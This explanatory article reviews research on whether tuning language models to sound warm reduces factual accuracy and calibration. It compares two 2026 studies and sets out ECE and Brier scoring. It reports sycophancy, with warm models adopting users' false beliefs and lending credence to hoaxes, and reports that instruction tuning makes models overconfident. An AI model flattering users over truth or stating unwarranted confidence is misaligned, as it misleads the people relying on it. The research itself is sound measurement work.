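# Why fine-tuning for conversational style can erode factual calibration

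## What is calibration, and what does fine-tuning for style change?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models in stages, and some of the later training shapes how friendly, casual or chatty the model sounds. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" when it introduced an earlier version of the company's public guide to how its models should behave. The companies keep adjusting their models' style. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, reported one such update in June 2026, aimed mostly at the quality of conversation.

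Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence and about 800 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration matters because people and software use confidence to decide which answers to check. If two models are each right 90% of the time, one that expresses doubt when it is wrong is much more useful than one that sounds equally sure of everything.

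Training a model to sound a certain way may also change its accuracy, its confidence, or both. These are different problems, and a study that finds one has not necessarily found the other.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to each next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

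Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to answer users. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the responses in them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only in the responses, so it learns to write replies rather than questions. The adjustments are also smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. A base model that has gone through SFT, and usually further training after it, is called an instruction-tuned model.

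A chat template formats these conversations by wrapping each message in special markers that show whether it came from the system (hidden instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. The final marker opens an assistant turn for the model to fill in, so a chat model is still continuing a document, one laid out as a dialogue. The template may itself affect confidence, but most earlier work had tested tuned models only with the template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the same tuned models with and without it, and traced most of the calibration loss to the tuning and a smaller part to the template.

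Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r$. The standard version assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

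The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Because the score only approximates what people want, they usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the tuned model close to the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

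Many of the experiments on style use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources than adjusting all the weights. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The model then computes with $W + BA$, where $BA$ is usually multiplied by a scaling factor. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, where the short side of each thin matrix is 8 numbers long, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

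### Why tone is not a separate layer

The same weights produce a model's wording, the facts it states and its confidence.

Suppose a training example reads "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." SFT raises the probability of every token in that reply, without distinguishing style ("Great question") from content ("Canberra"). The weight changes apply to every later prompt, including prompts about medicine or tax law. Earlier words also affect later ones, so a correction becomes less likely after a reply opens with "You're right". A model's confidence in an answer can be read from its token probabilities, so changing the weights can change that confidence even when the answer stays the same.

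LoRA does not get around this. The original weights are still there, but the model runs on the sum.

According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. If so, a change of tone should leave the facts largely intact. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. He also writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is". But his argument is about how much later training can add, so it does not show that a modest change of tone takes anything away. Shared weights make side effects possible, but their size can only be determined by measurement.

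### Four things a study may measure

Factual accuracy is the share of questions with checkable answers that a model gets right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia should answer Canberra.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. To test for it, researchers repeat a question with a wrong belief attached ("I think it's Sydney") and measure how often the model's answer changes. A model can do well on plain questions and still adopt the user's wrong belief, so an accuracy score alone isn't enough to detect sycophancy.

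Calibration comes in two kinds, because there are two places to look for confidence. One is the probability that the model gives its answer tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. For multiple-choice questions, they can simply read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of the token "true".

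The other place to find a model's confidence is in its text, where it can appear in words or as a percentage, such as "I'm 90% sure". This is called verbalised confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense collected it once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Someone chatting with an assistant sees only the verbalised confidence, along with looser signals such as hedging or declining to answer. Verbalised confidence is therefore closer to what users experience when conversational style changes, although token probabilities are often easier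 to collect on open models.

Both kinds of calibration are hardest to measure where style matters most. Unlike a multiple-choice question, which has one right letter, a friendly paragraph of advice has many acceptable wordings, and the probability of any one of them is little indication of whether the advice is sound.

### Two formulas and ten questions

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

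$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. A model that answers ten questions, each at 70% confidence, and gets seven right has an ECE of 0 because its confidence equals its accuracy. Each right answer adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The total is 2.1, which divided by ten questions gives a score of 0.21. The table compares this model with two versions that tuning might produce.

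| | Right answers | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Tuned, more confident | 7 of 10 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tuned, less accurate | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the model has lost no facts, so it would pass an accuracy benchmark, but it is now right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 95%. In the third row, the model makes more errors but is still perfectly calibrated, because its confidence fell by the same amount as its accuracy. More errors alone therefore don't show worse calibration. If confidence had stayed at 70% while accuracy dropped to 60%, ECE would have risen to 0.10. Distinguishing these two cases requires recording confidence as well as accuracy.

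The Brier score went up in both tuned cases, for different reasons. When every answer carries the same confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of them is right, the formula reduces to

$$\text{Brier} = (c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap, and the second depends only on accuracy. In the second row, the whole increase comes from the first term ($0.25^2 = 0.0625$), and in the third row it comes from the second term. So a worse Brier score after tuning isn't enough alone to establish a loss of calibration either.

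ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of 0 but gives no hint about which answers are wrong. In this example, a model that put 100% on its seven right answers and 0% on its three wrong ones would also have an ECE of 0, and would be far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two: it is 0.21 for the model that puts 70% on every answer and 0 for the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. ECE also depends on how confidence is binned and which options are counted. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score a model's confidence in all four options of a question, while others score only the option it picks, so ECE figures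 from different papers are often not comparable.

Current models' confidence does not always match their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and scored them with the Brier score. The most accurate model did not get the best score, even though the term $a(1-a)$ shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, which favors more accurate models. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random baseline.

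Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. They call the review illustrative, but this lack of reporting helps explain why so much of the evidence on style tuning concerns accuracy.

### What style tuning consists of

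The simplest way to fine-tune for style is to train on rewritten conversations. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make the replies in real chat logs sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then ran SFT on the rewritten conversations, a process called warmth fine-tuning. A neutral control, a second model tuned on the original conversations, helps separate the effect of tone from the effect of further training.

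Preference data can also shape a model's tone. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation. One reply says to practise the slides and stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds stressful, then gives similar advice. If raters tend to choose the second, the reward model will learn to score that tone higher, whether or not anyone intended to teach it.

Character training, also called persona training, is more deliberate. Developers write down the traits they want and build training data around them. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3. In its version, the model generates user questions relevant to a trait, writes several answers, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Little is public about how companies do character training, and Lambert writes that the core trade-offs are still unknown as of 2026.

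Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as a humorous assistant saying it is not afraid to tease. A larger "teacher" model answered prompts while following those statements, and the model being trained answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the teacher's answers. The tuned model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and SFT on this material deepened the persona. Both stages used LoRA.

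Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas on standard benchmarks and concluded that only a deliberately harmful one had notably reduced capability. However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the "loving" persona lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B from 54.7% to 47.4%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on each figure. The same persona barely changed the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (45.9% to 45.4%) and raised that of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 43.9% to 46.6%. Qwen's score did not fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Warmth is a poor explanation for Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA, because a "flourishing" persona, which they describe as candid and given to hard truths, lowered the same model's score to 47.9%. Something the two training runs had in common may be responsible, but there was no neutral control to test this. These benchmarks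 also measured accuracy, not calibration.

Researchers use several terms for how such damage happens. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. Gradient interference occurs when a weight change that improves one objective worsens another. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes performance on another worse than it would have been without that training. Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA fits this last definition. It is impossible to tell from the score whether the model lost the facts or still holds them and now favours other answers.

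## Does training a model to sound warm make it less accurate?

Two studies from 2026 give the best evidence on this question, and they disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, found that the warm versions gave more wrong answers, and attributed the increase to the warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three smaller models and added a neutral control, which the first study lacked. Their neutral models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, and sometimes more.

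The two teams trained their models differently and marked the answers differently, so both results may be right.

### How the Oxford team made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. They filtered out unsafe material and sorted the rest into six types: refusals, factual questions, creative requests, technical requests, advice and everything else. They sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing.

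GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) published its instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of the same study. GPT-4o was to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", leave facts, code and equations unchanged, and add little length. The researchers later compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, several per cent of the others could contain new errors, and the warm models would have learned from them.

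The five models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, and GPT-4o, all already instruction-tuned. The researchers fine-tuned the four open models using LoRA at rank 8 with a learning rate of 0.00001. For GPT-4o, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the weights.

The researchers tracked a warmth score called SocioT Warmth to decide when to stop training. It uses GPT-2, a small and much older model, to compare how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after epoch 2.

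The score is crude. Shi and colleagues found that "Just OK." scored higher than a long sympathetic reply, and that the score matched human judgements of which reply was more empathetic only about 31% of the time. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and the raters found the tuned models warmer, so the training worked as intended.

### More errors on all four tests

The researchers tested the models on four sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and disinformation). They used 500 questions from each of the first three sets and all 125 from Disinfo. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong. When the researchers checked this marking for the preprint, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater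 on 90% of answers and with the other on 86%.

After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points, estimated with a logistic regression that controlled for the test and the model. This is a large change, because the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The relative increase averaged about 60% across the tests.

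Ibrahim and colleagues give an example of such an error on their project website. Most models respond that the idea of coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might respond that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

In the abstract, however, they say errors rose by 10 to 30 points, well above their own average. That range most likely comes from the preprint's breakdown by model and context. The table below shows part of that breakdown, averaged over the four tests. Each figure is how many points higher the warm model's error rate was than the original's.

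| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Across all contexts in the preprint, about a third of the gaps reach 10 points, and nearly all of those belong to Mistral Small and Qwen. The headline range therefore describes the two worst-affected models and a few contexts with large gaps. For plain questions, 7 points is a better estimate for a typical model, and the gap for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was about 4 points.

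The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), makes this even less clear by giving the range as 10 to 30 "per cent more mistakes". For a model that gets 20% of questions wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would mean an error rate of 22%, while a rise of 10 percentage points would mean 30%.

### Sad users and false beliefs

To imitate real conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues added a few words about the user to each question. These expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model (closeness, deference or superiority) or how much was at stake. In the regression, sadness widened the gap between warm and original models the most, to 11.9 points. Deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

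On average, the gap was larger when the user was sad, but that increase comes from Qwen and the two Llama models. For GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the gap was smaller when the user was sad.

In the sycophancy test, where the user stated a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Most of the 11-point gap is the same loss of accuracy that appeared on ordinary questions. In the preprint's regression, the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no false belief and 11.0 when they did, so sycophancy accounts for about 3.4 points.

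### What the Oxford controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran several checks.

The researchers first checked for general damage. Most warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. General damage is a poor explanation for the errors because Llama 8B, which lost the most on MMLU, lost almost nothing on plain questions. Mistral Small lost the most on plain questions, yet its MMLU score stayed at 70.5%.

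However, MMLU answers are letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, while the four main tests took free text. The warm models may still have been able to answer correctly but done so less often in conversation.

Differences in reply length explained little of the rise in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Longer replies had more chances to be marked right because GPT-4o, the grader, had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

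A possible weakness in the scoring is that the researchers left out refusals on every test except Disinfo, where they counted a refusal as correct. According to the preprint, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version only 50. If the refused questions were hard, dropping them made the original look more accurate than it was. This could widen the gap between the two versions by at most a few points on that one test, and it can't explain the result for Mistral Small, which refused more often after warmth fine-tuning and still had the largest loss of accuracy.

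The most important control was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and context, the cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. They made fewer errors than the warm versions throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The warm and cold training settings were identical for the two open models. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a lower learning rate on the cold data because training was unstable, so that comparison is less well controlled.

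This is good evidence that warm training does worse than cold training, but cold training is not a neutral baseline. In the preprint, cold fine-tuning raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, and it helped in every other context too. If terse replies suit quiz questions, the benefit of the cold style could hide some harm from the fine-tuning itself. Testing this requires a control model fine-tuned in a neutral style.

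### A control with no rewriting

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations. They made one version with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. A third version, discussed with the remedies, matched the tone to the subject. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

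The table gives the percentage scores of each model before tuning, after neutral tuning and after warm tuning, in that order.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |
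| MASK (belief honesty) | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

The first three rows are knowledge tests that the Oxford team also used. Across those tests and all three models, neutral tuning lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points and warm tuning by 5.9. So fine-tuning without warmth can produce a loss nearly as large as the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

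Beyond that, warmth doesn't consistently raise or lower accuracy. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points below the neutral ones, while the warm DeepSeek scored 9 points above. Shi and colleagues give no error bars. With 500 questions, the sampling error on a difference like this is about 3 points, so the 4-point gaps could be noise. They also report two different MedQA scores for the untuned Llama, 59% in one experiment and 55% in another.

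Their sycophancy test has little bearing on the Oxford result. It uses opinion questions from surveys on philosophy, language research and politics, and measures how often a model picks the view the user has already expressed. Most of these questions have no checkable answer, so agreeing with the user isn't a factual error. The untuned models already agreed with the user 94% to 96% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to raise that rate.

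In the body of their paper, Shi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy losses reflect both the training data and the tone. They write that "Warmth still matters", because uniformly warm replies did more damage on some tests than replies with a varied tone. In their abstract, however, they write, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." Distribution shift is a difference between the training data, here long chats, and the test data, here single questions.

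Shi and colleagues' data supports only the version of the claim in the body of their paper. Even the part about distribution shift is partly a guess, because a neutral control can show that training on these conversations does harm, but not why. The original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so the models may have learned from an older chatbot's worse answers. DeepSeek-R1 may also have stopped reasoning at length, which would explain its 27-point fall on GSM8K. Shi and colleagues did find that a smaller dataset built from the same kinds of task as the tests did much less damage, which supports the distribution shift explanation.

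### Why the two controls gave different answers

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on ShareGPT conversations was harmful only when the replies were warm, but Shi and colleagues found it harmful even when they weren't. The two experiments differ in almost every setting that could affect the result.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
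| Epochs | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 |
| Conversations per update | 16 | 32 |
| Models | 8B to GPT-4o | 8B only |
| Replies in the control | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Answers on knowledge tests | Free text | Multiple choice or short answer |
| Marking on those tests | GPT-4o as judge | Exact match |

Heavier training on smaller models could explain much of the damage in the neutral control. If each conversation counts as one training example, the Oxford models went through about 200 weight updates, while the models of Shi and colleagues went through about 500 at twice the learning rate. The models Shi and colleagues used were also all small, and in the Oxford study only the one 8B model lost much on MMLU.

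The Oxford data gives some support to this. Cold fine-tuning changed Qwen 32B's accuracy by no more than about 1.3 points in any of the 18 combinations of context and belief. It's more likely that the training did this model little harm at those settings than that the cold style cancelled out hidden harm almost exactly every time. The warm version lost 9.7 points on plain questions.

In the Oxford study, GPT-4o wrote the warm replies and then removed the warmth from them to produce the cold ones, so the two sets have the same author but different styles. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the neutral replies are ChatGPT's own words and the warm replies are a later rewrite. If rewriting also made the replies clearer or better organised, it would have offset some of the harm from warmth. A neutral paraphrase by GPT-4o would address both this problem and the fact that cold replies aren't neutral,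 but neither team tried one.

Answer format may be the most important difference between the studies. Shi and colleagues mostly asked for a letter, a number or a short phrase, and one of their sample prompts asks for only a number in a fixed data format. Such answers leave a model very little room to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warmth had little effect when the answer was a letter or a number; the accuracy losses they found were in free-text answers. Shi and colleagues found no extra harm from warmth on multiple-choice questions, which is roughly what Ibrahim and colleagues' results would predict.

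Test format can change scores a lot. Before any tuning, the same Llama 8B model scored 77.1% on GSM8K in the Oxford study, where the researchers had it reason step by step, and 39% in the other study. The GSM8K figures for Llama in the table above may depend more on whether the model writes out its working than on how much mathematical ability it kept after tuning.

The MASK scores aren't comparable either. Both teams used 125 items from this benchmark, but Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers to questions about conspiracy theories, while Shi and colleagues scored whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure (belief honesty). One item is a request for a persuasive article "proving" that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax.

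The results suggest two separate effects. Fine-tuning a small model on old chat logs can lower its accuracy by several points, whatever the tone of the replies. Training on warm replies lowers accuracy more than training on cold ones, at least when the model answers in free text. The 7.43 points reflect the whole effect of warmth fine-tuning on the Oxford models, and it is unknown how much of that is due to warmth itself.

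### Warmth without any training

Both teams also made models warm by changing only the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. This leaves the weights unchanged, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain any resulting drop in accuracy.

When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their models the same warmth instructions, the effects were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions. It fell only when the user stated a false belief and was also sad, angry or facing high stakes, and the drop was less than 4 points.

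Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on Llama 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The prompts ranged from a plain request for accuracy to "extreme" empathy, and included the Oxford warmth prompt. The table compares the Oxford prompt with the plain request for accuracy.

| Test | Llama 8B: plain | Llama 8B: warm | GPT-4o-mini: plain | GPT-4o-mini: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74.3 | 57.9 | 82.0 | 80.9 |
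| MedQA | 55.0 | 42.6 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
| Open-ended medical reasoning | 43.4 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| TriviaQA | 66.4 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 64.6 | 91.5 | 84.6 |

Llama's losses fit poorly with the paper's title, which says that empathy is not the scapegoat. The model lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and half of its medical reasoning score with no change to its weights. Prompt length doesn't explain the losses, because another detailed prompt, which put accuracy first and allowed warmth second, raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to 79.9%.

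GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop on TriviaQA in the table probably overstates what it got wrong, because exact-match marking penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Under the extreme empathy prompt, it lost only about 1 point on that test. Shi and colleagues suspect that Llama's large gain in mathematics came from the detail of the prompt, which may have helped a weak model organise its reasoning. The effect of a warm prompt therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, as they argue, but the prompt alone can do serious harm.

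None of their prompts stopped the models from agreeing with the user's opinions. Under the best one, GPT-4o-mini still sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Newer models seem easier to steer. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, a system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight recent models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But seven of them also failed more often to validate users when validation was appropriate. In a smaller trial with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two. So tone and agreement remain linked in recent models, even when a developer is trying to change only one of them.

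### Emotional questions can raise honesty scores

Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. Shi and colleagues also studied emotional questions, using a benchmark called EmoFact. They made 13,312 emotional variants of 1,664 questions from ten test sets by adding a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after each question. They ran these on Llama 8B and DeepSeek-R1, each in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned on the smaller dataset that resembled the tests.

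Belief honesty rose by 5 to 24 points in all six cases. For the original Llama, it rose from 36% to 47%. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes a model respond more carefully, putting honest help ahead of agreement.

A more mundane explanation is that the emotional sentence distracts the model. In many of the honesty items, the user requests misinformation, such as an article about a faked moon landing. If the user adds that they are in despair, the model may respond to the despair and never write the article. An evasive reply doesn't contradict the model's beliefs, so it can pass as honest. Consistent with this explanation, the original Llama's honesty rose by 24 points when the emotion came after the request and fell by 1 point when it came before. Its score on medical reasoning also dropped, from 43% to 29%. Shi and colleagues noticed that it sometimes sent people with emotional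 medical questions to crisis-support services, which would count as a failure on a medical test.

Emotion lowered scores on TriviaQA, which tests plain factual recall, by up to 5 points in every case but one, where the score stayed level. The warm versions weren't clearly more affected than the originals: emotion lowered Llama's score by 4 points before warm tuning and 5 after, and DeepSeek's by 4 before and 1 after. This suggests that warm training doesn't inevitably make a model more sensitive to emotion. It doesn't refute the Oxford finding about sadness, though, because these warm models learned from different data and gave short answers rather than free text.

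### A study that saw no damage

An earlier study, *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025), had a more reassuring result. The researchers trained models to talk naturally enough for a voice assistant. Both worked at Restack, a company that sells tools for running such models. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and then rephrase the answers in a conversational tone. They fine-tuned a very small Llama model (1 billion weights), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on up to 9,000 of these pairs.

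The training made responses more conversational, as intended. A response counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which measures how easy a text is to read. The share of such responses rose from 23% to 97% for the small Llama and from 29% to 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Marquardt and Brule concluded that fine-tuning had not degraded the content.

Their evidence for that second claim is weak because they measured how similar each answer was to the expected answer instead of marking it right or wrong. They used another model to turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists. Similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.86 for the small Llama and from 0.85 to 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

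A similarity measure like this mostly detects whether two texts are about the same thing. One of the study's training answers says that a swimming pool closed in 1967. A reply that gave 1976 in otherwise identical words would be wrong but still score very high. The expected answers were also in the conversational style, so a model could raise its score just by learning to sound like them. The tuned Llama with 1 billion weights scored as well as the untuned GPT-4o-mini, though it is unlikely to have known as much about Wikipedia. The study is good evidence that answers can stay on topic after a change of tone, but it provides almost no evidence about accuracy.

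### None of these studies measured calibration

Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. counted right and wrong answers. Neither team compared the models' confidence with their accuracy, so there is no ECE or Brier score for any of the warm models. More errors alone don't show worse calibration. Marquardt and Brule didn't measure calibration either.

The published examples don't settle whether warm models become more or less confident. In the press release, one warm model responded that many people believe Hitler escaped to Argentina and that declassified documents support the idea, which gives a false claim far too much credit. Another warm model, when asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, answered that some people believe they were and others have doubts, which expresses too little confidence in a true claim.

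## Does fine-tuning for chat make models overconfident?

Yes, instruction-tuned models are usually much more overconfident than the base models they came from, at least judging by the probabilities they give their answers. But instruction tuning changes format, content and tone at once, and there seems to be no published test of calibration after training that changed only tone.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained with RLHF were better calibrated in the confidence they stated than in their token probabilities.

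### The same models before and after tuning

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares base models with the instruction-tuned versions that the same companies released. The table shows some of its results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | ECE: base | ECE: tuned |
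|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy barely moved in most of these models, so the rise in ECE comes almost entirely from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Gemma 3 12B got about a third of those questions right both before and after tuning.

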